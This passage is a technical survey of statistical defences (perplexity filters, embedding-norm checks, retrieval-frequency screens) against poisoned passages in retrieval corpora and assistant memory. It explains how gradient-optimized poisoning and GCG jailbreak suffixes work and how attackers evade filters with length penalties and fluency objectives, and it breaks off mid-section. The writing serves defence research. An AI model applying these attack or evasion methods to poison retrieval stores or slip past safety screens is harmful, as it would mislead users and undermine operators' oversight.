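# Perplexity and embedding outlier detection against adversarial passages in retrieval corpora and assistant memory

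## How retrieval works, and what a statistical screen measures

Many AI systems look up text before they answer a question. A company chatbot searches the company's documents, a web assistant searches pages, and a personal assistant searches notes it has saved about its user. In this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds a handful of relevant passages in a store, and a large language model (LLM) reads them together with the question and writes the answer. Such a system can draw on documents that are private or newer than the model. But anyone who gets a passage into the store may be able to shape the answers without access to the model. Security researchers call it corpus poisoning when someone adds a few passages so that searches return them and the system repeats or acts on their contents.

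One defence against planted passages is a statistical screen, which computes a number for each passage and flags abnormal values without judging whether the passage is true. The number may be the passage's perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model), its position relative to other passages once the search component has converted them to vectors, or the share of different searches that return it. Each measure can help only if planted text differs measurably from ordinary text in some way besides being false.

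### From text to a ranked list

The search component, or retriever, uses a neural network called an encoder to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, rather than matching words. The encoder reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dialog Inpainting* (2022), a paper on turning documents into dialogues, averages the encoder's output over the whole text and projects the result onto 768 numbers. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) instead takes the output at a single marker token at the start, which is also 768 numbers. In both designs, changing any one token can shift the embedding slightly, and attacks that search token by token exploit this.

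Training gives the embedding vectors their meaning. The encoder receives a query, the passage that answers it and some passages that do not, and the training procedure adjusts the network until the right passage scores above the others. This objective does not reward truth or readability.

Two scores are in common use. The inner product multiplies the query's numbers with the passage's numbers, position by position, and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two arrows, so that only the angle between them counts:

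cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The difference between cosine and inner product matters for an attacker. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, with a query at (0.6, 0.8), passage A at the same point, and passage B at (3, 1). By cosine, A scores higher, with 1.0 against 0.82. By inner product, B scores higher, with 2.6 against 1.0, although it points about 35 degrees away from the query, because its embedding has a greater length, or norm. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced a much-copied retriever known as DPR, uses the plain inner product and notes that the two scores are equal when every embedding has length 1.

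The system encodes its passages once, when it builds the index. When a question arrives, it encodes only the query, compares it with the stored vectors and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Comparing a query with every vector in a large collection is slow, so working systems use special index structures and search algorithms (*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval*, 2022). *k* is small, often five or twenty, and a passage that just misses the top *k* has no effect.

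An assistant's memory often uses the same retrieval method. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. An LLM reads each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and extracts standalone facts. The system embeds each fact and retrieves the ten most similar stored memories. The LLM then decides whether to add the fact, merge it into an existing entry, delete an entry it contradicts, or do nothing.

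Other designs leave less for an embedding screen to inspect. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 memory systems for agents (LLMs that carry out tasks with tools). Mem0, MemTree and LightMem search by vector similarity. Zep combines cosine similarity with keyword search and a walk through a graph of linked facts, so it can retrieve an entry for reasons that the entry's embedding does not show. MEM1 and MemAgent keep their memory inside the model's working context and have no index. Zhou and colleagues say the main difference from ordinary RAG is that an agent's memory changes constantly as the agent works, whereas a RAG corpus is static and the system only reads from it.

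### What a planted passage has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that an attacker's passage must meet. The retriever must return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the LLM, after reading it, must give the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). These can conflict, because a passage that merely repeats the question will match it almost perfectly but give the LLM no answer to use. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to supply the false answer. They added five such passages per target question to a store of 2,681,468 clean texts and, without access to the retriever, got the false answer for 97% of the questions.

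*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that optimized strings of tokens to score well against many queries at once. A single string reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test questions with the Contriever retriever and for none with DPR. The strings read as nonsense, and although they could be retrieved, Zou and colleagues found them ineffective at steering an LLM's answer. Zhong and colleagues also tried strings that opened with a fixed conspiracy claim. A set of ten still came up for 59.6% of questions, down from 98.1% without the claim, so adding it weakened the attack but did not prevent it.

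Assistant memory adds a step before retrieval, because the system must first decide to save the entry. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted instructions in a document that a user asks an assistant to read. They then checked whether the assistant saved a false memory about the user, whether that memory came up in a later conversation, and whether it changed what the assistant did. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 trials that aimed at later tool use. When a separate memory manager handled saving and retrieval, the full attack produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 41.0 to 73.9% of conversational tests.

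### Who can add entries

Nearly anyone can get text into a corpus gathered from the public web. Zou and colleagues list edits to Wikipedia, fake news and purpose-built websites, and they cite an estimate, described as conservative in its source, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Insiders can add text to a company's private store. The Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes lists of common software risks, put "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" on its 2025 list for LLM applications. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, notes that this category includes poisoning.

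Text enters assistant memory less obviously, because nobody has to approve each entry. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in 2024, the model saved notes during a conversation, mostly on a clear cue such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats without any such request. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists further sources, which depend on plan and region. They include uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and some of that text comes from people other than the user.

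Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and one of the companies sold security products. These attempts were not confirmed to have worked. Microsoft says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

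The text a screen examines also depends on how it was added. A web page enters a corpus more or less as its author wrote it, while a memory entry is usually the assistant's paraphrase. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), a single-author preprint on screening agent memory, reports that Mem0's rewriting prevented any retrieval of entries from AgentPoison, an attack that depends on exact wording. The same rewriting would turn a plainly worded lie into a short sentence in the style of the other entries, with very little in its wording for a screen to detect.

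### Perplexity and the other two statistics

A language model reads text from left to right and assigns a probability to each next token. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Suppose a four-token text gets the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92, their average is 1.38, and exp(1.38) is about 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely options at every step. Four tokens at 0.001 each give a perplexity of 1,000. Natural prose tends towards the first case and a string of unrelated tokens towards the second, and a perplexity filter relies on that gap.

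A perplexity screen requires only a scoring model. It doesn't have to be the model that writes the answers, but it must not change, because two models will give different perplexities for the same text, and a cutoff fitted to one is of little use with the other.

To check a passage's position in embedding space, the defender has to run the retriever's own encoder and hold a reference set of clean entries, since an embedding is unusual only by comparison. The defender might measure the embedding's distance from the centre of the clean entries, its distance to its nearest neighbours, or its norm. To measure retrieval frequency, the defender runs a sample of queries that resembles what users will ask, counts how often each passage makes the top *k*, and looks for hubs, which are passages retrieved for an unusually large share of unrelated queries.

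A defender can compute an entry's perplexity before it is stored, and also its position in embedding space if the reference set already exists. Retrieval frequency is harder to measure that early, because it depends on the other entries in the store. Gowda measured this with MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary queries. MINJA's entries were retrieved for 14% of target queries in a mixed store of 1,000 memories, and for 58% in a store of similar size that drew on question-answering passages and was more uniform in topic. To count retrievals properly, a defender has to add the entry to the index or to a trial copy of it. Gowda's own detector skips this step and compares each candidate with a log of recent queries when it is written, which takes about 2 milliseconds per entry.

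The delay may be tolerable for a document collection, since an operator can scan the index overnight and delete what looks wrong, but a memory takes in new entries all the time. Pulipaka and colleagues add that where a separate manager saves the entries, it runs only after the system has taken in the hostile text, so a defence cannot step in while the conversation is still running.

### Thresholds and error rates

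Each of these statistics yields a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the screen flags an entry. Suppose a store holds four clean entries with perplexities of 12, 20, 30 and 45, and three poisoned ones at 25, 60 and 900. A threshold of 50 flags two of the three poisoned entries (a true positive rate of 67%) and none of the clean ones (a false positive rate of zero). Lowering the threshold to 22 catches all three poisoned entries but also flags the clean entries at 30 and 45, which raises the false positive rate to 50%.

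The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned entry scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has twelve such pairs. The poisoned entries at 900 and 60 score higher than all four clean entries, and the one at 25 scores higher than two, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the poisoned entries had been fluent prose scoring 8, 10 and 15, only one pair in twelve would have been ranked correctly, for an AUC of 0.08, and the filter would mostly have flagged clean entries.

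A detector can have a good AUC and still be useless as a filter. Gowda's detector reached an AUC of 0.914 on MINJA's entries, but at its working threshold (the average clean score plus two standard deviations) it caught only 40% of them. On AgentPoison its AUC was 0.870 and it caught nothing. A more practical measure is the true positive rate at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate, which depends on the size of the store. A 1% false positive rate flags ten entries in a clean 1,000-entry memory, few enough for a person to review quickly. In the store Zou and colleagues tested, the same rate flags about 26,800 legitimate passages, while the attack plants only five for any given question.

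Perplexity thresholds also transfer poorly between corpora, because perplexity is low for text that resembles the scoring model's training data, and legitimate text varies widely in how closely it does. A cutoff of 50 that works on encyclopedia articles would flag ordinary entries in a store of part numbers or chat shorthand, which might score 200. Among boilerplate contracts that score around 5, the same cutoff would miss a planted entry at 40, even though it is a clear outlier there. A single rare token also raises perplexity more in a short passage than in a long one. If every token in an eight-token memory has probability 0.25, its perplexity is 4, and replacing one token with a rare surname of probability one in 100,000 raises it to about 14. In a 200-token passage, the same replacement raises perplexity only from 4 to 4.2.

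Embedding scores have the same weakness. Gowda's detector caught none of AgentPoison's entries until it was recalibrated with queries containing the attack's trigger (the word string that causes the planted entry to be retrieved). It then caught all of them, with no false alarms. This seems to require that such queries have already appeared in the log. The obvious remedy for these weaknesses is to fit the threshold on the store's own entries, but this requires a portion of the store that is known to be clean. Neither a public wiki nor a memory that a background process compiles from old chats comes with one.

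## Why gradient-optimized passages stand out

The case for statistical screening of retrieval corpora largely goes back to the attack that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023. Their paper is mainly about how easily a few passages can mislead a retriever, but a short appendix reports that the adversarial passages have very low probability under a language model and embeddings with unusually large norms. Both properties result from the objective that the attack optimizes.

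### What the attack optimizes

The attacker collects a set Q of queries like those that users will ask, and searches for the passage *a* with the highest average score against them:

a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) × Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a′)

E_q and E_p are the query and passage encoders, and the sum runs over the queries in Q. Averaging the scores is the same as scoring the passage once against the average query embedding. So the attacker needs a string of tokens whose embedding scores as high as possible against that average. To build several passages, Zhong and colleagues group similar queries and build one passage for each group.

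Trying every string is out of the question. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, put the number of possible 30-token passages at about 10^135 for a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. Zhong and colleagues therefore borrowed a shortcut from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who had used it to fool text classifiers. Each token enters the network as a vector, and the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the score fastest. If e_t is the vector of the current token, e_t′ the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient, then

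change in score ≈ (e_t′ − e_t) · g

Suppose the current token's embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1). A replacement at (3, 0) has an estimated gain of 0.5, and one at (1, 3) has an estimated loss of 0.2. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary at that position.

These estimates are rough because the score does not change linearly. When Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking with the true one, the gradient identified the best replacement only 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. It computes the actual score for each token on the list, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and moves to another position, repeating this process thousands of times.

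The objective does not reward grammar or sense. Suppose the search starts with "The river floods the valley every spring" and the target queries are about basketball. If replacing "river" with "rebounds" raises the average score from 0.31 to 0.36, the search keeps the change, and no later step is designed to repair the sentence. A passage that Zhong and colleagues optimized for basketball questions contained "bulls" and "russell", a team and a player, among dozens of words with no visible connection to the sport.

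In the original HotFlip work, Ebrahimi and colleagues altered existing texts and wanted readers to understand them as before, so they changed only about 4% of the characters on average. When they swapped whole words instead, they required each new word to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, and they left function words alone. Under these rules, one or two word swaps fooled the classifier in only 41 cases, 2% of the test sentences it had classified correctly. Someone who adds a new passage to a corpus has no original to preserve and can ignore these rules. The 2% doesn't apply to corpus poisoning, because getting a passage retrieved is a different task from fooling a classifier, but it gives some idea of how much freedom an attacker gives up by keeping text readable.

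Any search that selects tokens for similarity alone will tend to produce nonsense, even if it doesn't use gradients. Su and colleagues tested a search that drew candidate tokens at random and kept whichever raised the similarity score. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled question-passage pairs, one passage built this way reached the top 20 for 80% of test questions, compared with 91% for the gradient-based HotFlip.

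### How well the attack worked

Zhong and colleagues built 50-token passages from training questions and counted how many unseen test questions returned at least one of these passages in the top 20 results. They used Natural Questions (questions answered from Wikipedia) and MS MARCO (web search queries). Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the original and rerun success rates for Natural Questions, in per cent. Contriever-ms is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO. DPR-nq and DPR-mul are versions of DPR trained on one dataset and on several, respectively, and ANCE is another retriever trained on question-passage pairs.

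| Retriever | 1 passage: original | 1 passage: rerun | 10 passages: original | 10 passages: rerun | 50 passages: original | 50 passages: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

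A single planted passage was enough to compromise Contriever, while DPR and ANCE were far harder to attack. But with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, every retriever returned at least one of them for at least half of the test questions.

The rerun mostly matches the original figures, except for Contriever-ms, where one passage misled the retriever on 48.4% of questions instead of 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original paper, but its authors had not replied to them when the rerun was published. A single typo would not explain all the differences, because the rerun's figures are also well above the original ones with 10 and 50 passages. Whatever the cause, Contriever-ms looks much more vulnerable than the 2023 figures suggested.

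The passages also worked on other subjects. Fifty of them, built from Natural Questions for Contriever, reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a finance collection and 69.6% in a collection of arguments. Similar questions in the training set explain only part of this. For each test question, Zhong and colleagues found the most similar training question and inserted only the passage that scored best against it. In a collection of scientific papers, success fell from 76.1% to 25.2%. Most of the successes there had come from passages built for questions not especially similar to the one asked, as one would expect of passages that score high against almost everything.

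Gradient-optimized passages almost never worked on retrievers other than the one they were built for. Passages built for Contriever worked on Contriever-ms for fewer than 0.5% of questions, and passages built for one family of retrievers never worked on another. Li and colleagues tested passages built for each of seven retrievers on the others, and most of the success rates were 0.0%. An attacker who uses this method therefore needs the target retriever's weights, which are often easy to get because many systems use openly published retrievers.

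BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query, returned none of the adversarial passages built for Contriever. Zhong and colleagues also optimized passages directly against BM25. This produced strings such as "what" repeated fifty times, and BM25 returned none of those either.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the attack works without knowing any queries, by aiming the search at the average embeddings of groups of passages from the corpus. Against Contriever and Contriever-ms, adding passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus was enough for a success rate above 80% on the finance and argument collections. That is about six passages in the finance collection and roughly one in the argument collection. The attack barely affected DPR. They also cut the time needed to produce one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware by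 averaging the query embeddings before the search instead of scoring each query separately.

The success rates in these experiments are hard to transfer to a working system because Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the tokens the encoder receives. In practice, an attacker submits text, which the system splits into tokens again. The tokens "foot" and "ball" might become the single token "football", which affects the embedding differently. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) reports that this mismatch was the main reason for the attack's weak results when its output was inserted as text. On three of the nine retrievers tested, the attack reached the top ten less often than a passage with the target query simply pasted in. The paper's own attack, GASLITE, discards any token swap that would not survive conversion to text and back.

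An attack is likely to succeed more often in a smaller store. Su and colleagues tested HotFlip on samples of 10,000 passages, and one passage reached ANCE's top 20 results for 65.7% of Natural Questions test questions, compared with 1.0% in the full collection of 2.7 million. Their passages were shorter and other settings differed, but the main reason is probably that fewer genuine passages were competing for the 20 places. Most company stores and nearly all assistant memories are closer in size to the small samples.

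### Improbable text

A replacement token chosen for its effect on similarity usually has a low probability under a language model, and it also makes the following tokens harder to predict. Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.1, so that the passage has a perplexity of 10. Replacing ten of the tokens with ones that have a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 40, even if the other forty keep their old probabilities. The search replaces most or all of the tokens, and replacing all fifty with tokens of that probability raises the perplexity to 10,000.

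To check for this trace, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to compute the average log-likelihood per token of Wikipedia passages and ten adversarial passages. This score is the negative log of perplexity, so it ranks passages in the opposite order. It separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Ten passages is a very small sample. A filter that catches only 74% of such passages would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. The ten were also alike, because they all came from one attack on one retriever with one set of questions. Zhong and colleagues charted the two distributions but reported no threshold or false positive rate. In a corpus of 2.7 million passages, even a tiny overlap could mean thousands of false alarms. Nonsense also stands out most easily against edited prose like Wikipedia's.

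Later work supports the finding for attacks of this type. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages begin with a readable claim, followed by 100 optimized tokens. A GPT-2 perplexity filter still worked on them when its threshold was set at the highest perplexity among clean passages, so that it flagged none of the clean ones. Su and colleagues did not test a filter, but they concede that the output of their improved search often lacks coherence and would be easy to detect.

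Passages optimized against newer retrievers look no more natural. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applies HotFlip to retrievers built on large language models, again with 50 optimized tokens per document. The examples for one of them, DIVER, often mix several languages and scripts, probably because such a model has a multilingual vocabulary and the search takes useful tokens from any part of it. In an English-language store, a check for mixed scripts might catch such passages without a language model.

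### Long vectors

The second trace depends on how the retriever computes its scores. Rearranged, the formula for cosine similarity gives the inner product as

E_q(q) · E_p(p) = ‖E_q(q)‖ × ‖E_p(p)‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. For a given query, ‖E_q(q)‖ is the same for every passage and has no effect on the ranking. That leaves the attacker two ways to raise a passage's score, by turning its embedding towards the query or by making it longer.

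Turning a passage's embedding toward the queries helps only up to a point if the passage has to match many different ones. A vector midway between two queries at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with both. With a hundred queries all at right angles to one another, the highest cosine one vector can have with all of them at once is 0.1. Real queries overlap more than that, but the compromise remains. Lengthening the vector requires no such compromise, because doubling its norm doubles its score against every query with which it has a positive cosine. Zhong and colleagues argued that an attacker should therefore concentrate on length, and the embeddings of the ten passages they optimized against Contriever did have much larger norms than those of Wikipedia passages.

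Suppose a query has norm 1, and a clean passage has a cosine of 0.4 with it and a norm of 1.5. The clean passage scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60. An adversarial passage is less relevant, with a cosine of 0.3, but its norm is 2.5, so it scores 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and ranks higher. If the system shortens every embedding longer than 1.75 to exactly 1.75, the adversarial passage's score drops to 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525, below the clean passage's unchanged 0.60.

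Zhong and colleagues proposed this kind of clipping as a defence. The formula printed in their paper appears to have its fraction upside down: it multiplies the embedding by ‖E_p(p)‖ / min(‖E_p(p)‖, α), where α is the maximum norm. For the adversarial passage above, that factor would be 2.5/1.75, or 1.43, and would stretch the embedding to a norm of 3.57. The form that shortens long vectors is

E_clip(p) = E_p(p) × min(‖E_p(p)‖, α) / ‖E_p(p)‖

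This gives a factor of 0.7 for the adversarial passage and leaves any embedding shorter than α unchanged. The results must come from this version or an equivalent one. Zhong and colleagues state that lowering α towards zero amounts to using cosine similarity, which is true only if clipping gives all the embeddings the same length.

They tested several values of α with Contriever on Natural Questions. Retrieval accuracy is measured on the top 20 results without any attack.

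| Maximum norm α | Attack success (%) | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4 | 56.7 |
| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Towards 0 (cosine similarity) | 0.0 | 49.8 |

Clipping norms at 1.75 cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%, or about 114 more failures on the 3,452 test questions. Full cosine similarity lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so the norms that Contriever learned in training seem to carry some useful information about relevance. Even the loosest limit tried, 2.25, provided most of the protection. However, Zhong and colleagues chose the range of limits after looking at the norms of the adversarial passages. An operator who has not yet seen an attack would have to set the limit from clean entries alone.

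Clipping shortens every long embedding in the index, legitimate or not, without flagging any. This makes search results slightly worse but raises no false alarms. A norm filter instead removes the entry or sends it to a person for review. On Contriever-ms, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a norm filter that discarded any passage whose embedding was longer than the longest clean one, and it removed the GASLITE passages.

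On Contriever-ms at least, a planted passage's norm grows even when the attack targets a single query. Zhong and colleagues thought that attacks on a narrower range of queries might be harder to spot by norm. With only one query to match, an attacker could aim directly at it and would have less need for length. But the search raises the inner product by whatever route is easiest, and on this retriever that includes length. Ben-Tov and Sharif give the example of a query about the name of a film cowboy's horse, for which the best genuine passage scored 1.97 and the planted one scored 4.29. The query scored 2.36 against its own text, so its norm is the square root of that, about 1.54. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the planted passage must have had a norm of at least about 2.8.

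### Where the traces weaken

Adversarial passages do not have clearly larger embedding norms on every retriever that uses the inner product. In their query-free attack on the argument collection, Li and colleagues found a norm of 8.51 for adversarial passages against Contriever and 1.69 for normal ones, a fivefold difference. Against Dragon+, a more recent retriever, the figures were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of 8%, so a threshold separating the two groups would have to be set very precisely. Dragon+ also resisted this version of the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because an attacker who cannot lengthen the embedding loses the easiest way to score well. If they are right, the norm is most informative on the retrievers that most need protection. But their attack that did use queries remained effective against Dragon+, and they did not report norms for that attack.

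Cosine similarity ignores embedding length, so attackers gain nothing by changing it, and a defender can't rely on norm checks to find their passages. This design is common. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a defence against corpus poisoning, scales both embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. Cosine similarity rules out the attacker's easiest method, which is to lengthen the embedding, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found inner-product retrievers more vulnerable on the whole. But cosine retrievers can still be attacked. When GASLITE targeted one known query at a time, its passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers in their main test, including those that use cosine similarity. In a more realistic trial, they promoted an invented phone brand on E5, a popular cosine retriever, in a corpus of more than 8 million passages. Ten optimized passages put the brand in the top ten for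 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone, while ten copies of the plain advertisement never did. The 0.0% in the last row of the clipping table comes from passages optimized for the inner product and then scored by cosine, so it does not show how cosine retrievers fare against direct attacks.

Attackers can also avoid long vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty on vector length to their objective and attacked Contriever-ms again with the norm filter in place. The new passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries. Without the filter, a single ordinary GASLITE passage had reached the top ten for every query, so the filter prevented most of the attack's success even when the attacker knew about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better-tuned penalty would make the attack more successful.

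The text trace is in principle easier to remove, because the search can score fluency along with similarity. Zhong and colleagues warned that attackers might build knowledge of natural language into the search, and Ben-Tov and Sharif, among others, have since done so. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports passages that make no sense to a reader but are still hard to detect by perplexity.

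## Controlled tests of perplexity filters on optimized text

Zhong and colleagues found that optimized passages have very low likelihood under a language model, but did not set a threshold and count the errors. Much of the early evidence on thresholds comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. One jailbreak method from 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of odd tokens to a harmful request. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to choose token swaps, but its swaps are meant to make the chatbot more likely to comply, while those in the attack on retrievers are meant to raise similarity to a set of queries.

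### Early filters for chatbot prompts

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Some scored below 18, but these still contained GCG's starting string of twenty exclamation marks and did not work as attacks. The rest scored above 200. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets. Those in proper English generally scored much lower than the attacks, but some other harmless prompts scored ten times higher.

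They then compared two fixed perplexity thresholds with a small classifier that used both perplexity and token count. They scored each with F2, which weights a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. On the GCG prompts, a threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 91.6% and the classifier scored 99.1%.

The trade-off is easier to see in the counts, which can be roughly reconstructed from these scores. The threshold of 400 must have caught nearly all of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set, with roughly 250 false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. The false positive rate was therefore about 1%, but around four in ten flagged prompts were harmless. At a threshold of 1,000, false alarms fell to a few dozen, but around 25 attacks got through. The classifier missed four attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

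Length helped because many harmless prompts with very high perplexity were only a word or short phrase long, while a GCG prompt contains a full request plus a suffix. Length would not help a memory screen much, since nearly all memory entries are short. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a simpler rule. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore flagged none of the plain requests and could be triggered only by text that GCG added. A second version split each prompt into consecutive ten-token windows and flagged the prompt if any window had a higher perplexity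 than every window in AdvBench.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five open chatbots, using each chatbot's own model to compute perplexity. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five, while the whole-text filter caught every one on four and missed 1% on ChatGLM. To measure false alarms, they ran the filters on ordinary instructions from another collection, AlpacaEval. The table gives the percentage of these that each filter flagged.

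| Scoring model | Whole-text filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

A rule that guaranteed no false alarms on AdvBench produced many on AlpacaEval, probably because AdvBench requests resemble one another much more than everyday instructions do. Jain and colleagues considered refusing about one in ten harmless prompts untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

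### What carries over to a document store

The main finding also applies to retrievers, since a search that ignores fluency produces improbable text whether it targets a chatbot or a retriever. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* reports that, in a test on the Quora collection of user questions, perplexity easily separated HotFlip passages from the genuine documents that ranked first. Newer scoring models can also detect such strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines GCG-style strings that a model's owner uses to recognize stolen copies. Perplexity under Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, separated 128 of these strings almost perfectly from real chatbot queries.

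The same paper notes that perplexity is the best possible test for telling a language model's text from tokens drawn uniformly at random. The reason is short. If the vocabulary has V tokens, random drawing gives every token the probability 1/V, so for a text of N tokens

ln( probability under the model / probability under random drawing ) = N × (ln V − ln perplexity)

Ranking texts of equal length by this ratio is the same as ranking them by perplexity, and a standard result in statistics shows that no other test detects random tokens better at the same false positive rate. This guarantee applies only to distinguishing model-like text from random tokens. GCG and HotFlip strings are close enough to random tokens for the test to work well, but planted passages in fluent prose are not.

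The error rates from the prompt experiments are harder to apply to document stores, because they were measured on chat messages and a store may hold tables, contracts or code. A chatbot can ask a user to rephrase a rejected prompt, but a legitimate document that a filter removes from an index may just be missing from the answers. However, an operator scanning a document store has more time, and can use a larger scoring model or a second check on flagged entries.

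A GCG prompt needs a readable request before its suffix, while a HotFlip passage may consist entirely of optimized tokens, which makes it easier for a whole-text filter to catch. But the passages that matter most for RAG must also carry a readable claim, so they mix ordinary and improbable text, as GCG prompts do.

### Scoring short windows

Suppose a passage contains 90 ordinary tokens with an average loss (negative log-probability) of 2.5 and ten optimized tokens with an average loss of 10. The average over all 100 tokens is

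(90 × 2.5 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 3.25

and the perplexity of the whole passage is exp(3.25), or about 26. Without the ten odd tokens it would be exp(2.5), or about 12. A whole-text filter has to work with the difference between 12 and 26, which is smaller than the natural variation in many collections. A window that contains just the ten odd tokens has a perplexity of exp(10), or about 22,000.

Whole-text perplexity becomes less sensitive to a short optimized string as the passage gets longer. With the same per-token losses, 20 optimized tokens in a 1,000-token passage raise its perplexity only from about 12 to about 14, while the window around those tokens still scores about 22,000.

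A window can be too long or too short. With the same losses, a 20-token window that contains all ten odd tokens and ten ordinary ones scores about 520, as does a ten-token window that contains only half of the odd string. Fixed, consecutive windows will sometimes split a string this way. Overlapping windows avoid this but produce more scores to compare. In a very short window, a single rare word can raise the score sharply. A surname with a probability of one in 100,000 gives a two-token window a perplexity of about 1,100, but a ten-token window only about 30.

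Checking each window separately also makes false alarms more likely. If a clean ten-token window has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and windows behave independently, a clean passage with ten windows has a 9.6% chance of being flagged. Keeping false alarms at 1% of such passages requires a threshold that only about one clean window in 1,000 exceeds. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using the highest-scoring window in each clean passage. Jain and colleagues similarly set theirs using the highest-scoring window in all of AdvBench. On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, their windowed filter flagged slightly fewer ordinary prompts than the whole-text filter.

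### When the attacker optimizes for fluency

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. They changed the GCG objective, which the search tries to make as small as possible, to

L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_ppl

L_target is low when the chatbot is likely to comply, and L_ppl is low when the string is probable under the language model. The weight α sets the balance between them, from only L_target at α = 0 to only L_ppl at α = 1.

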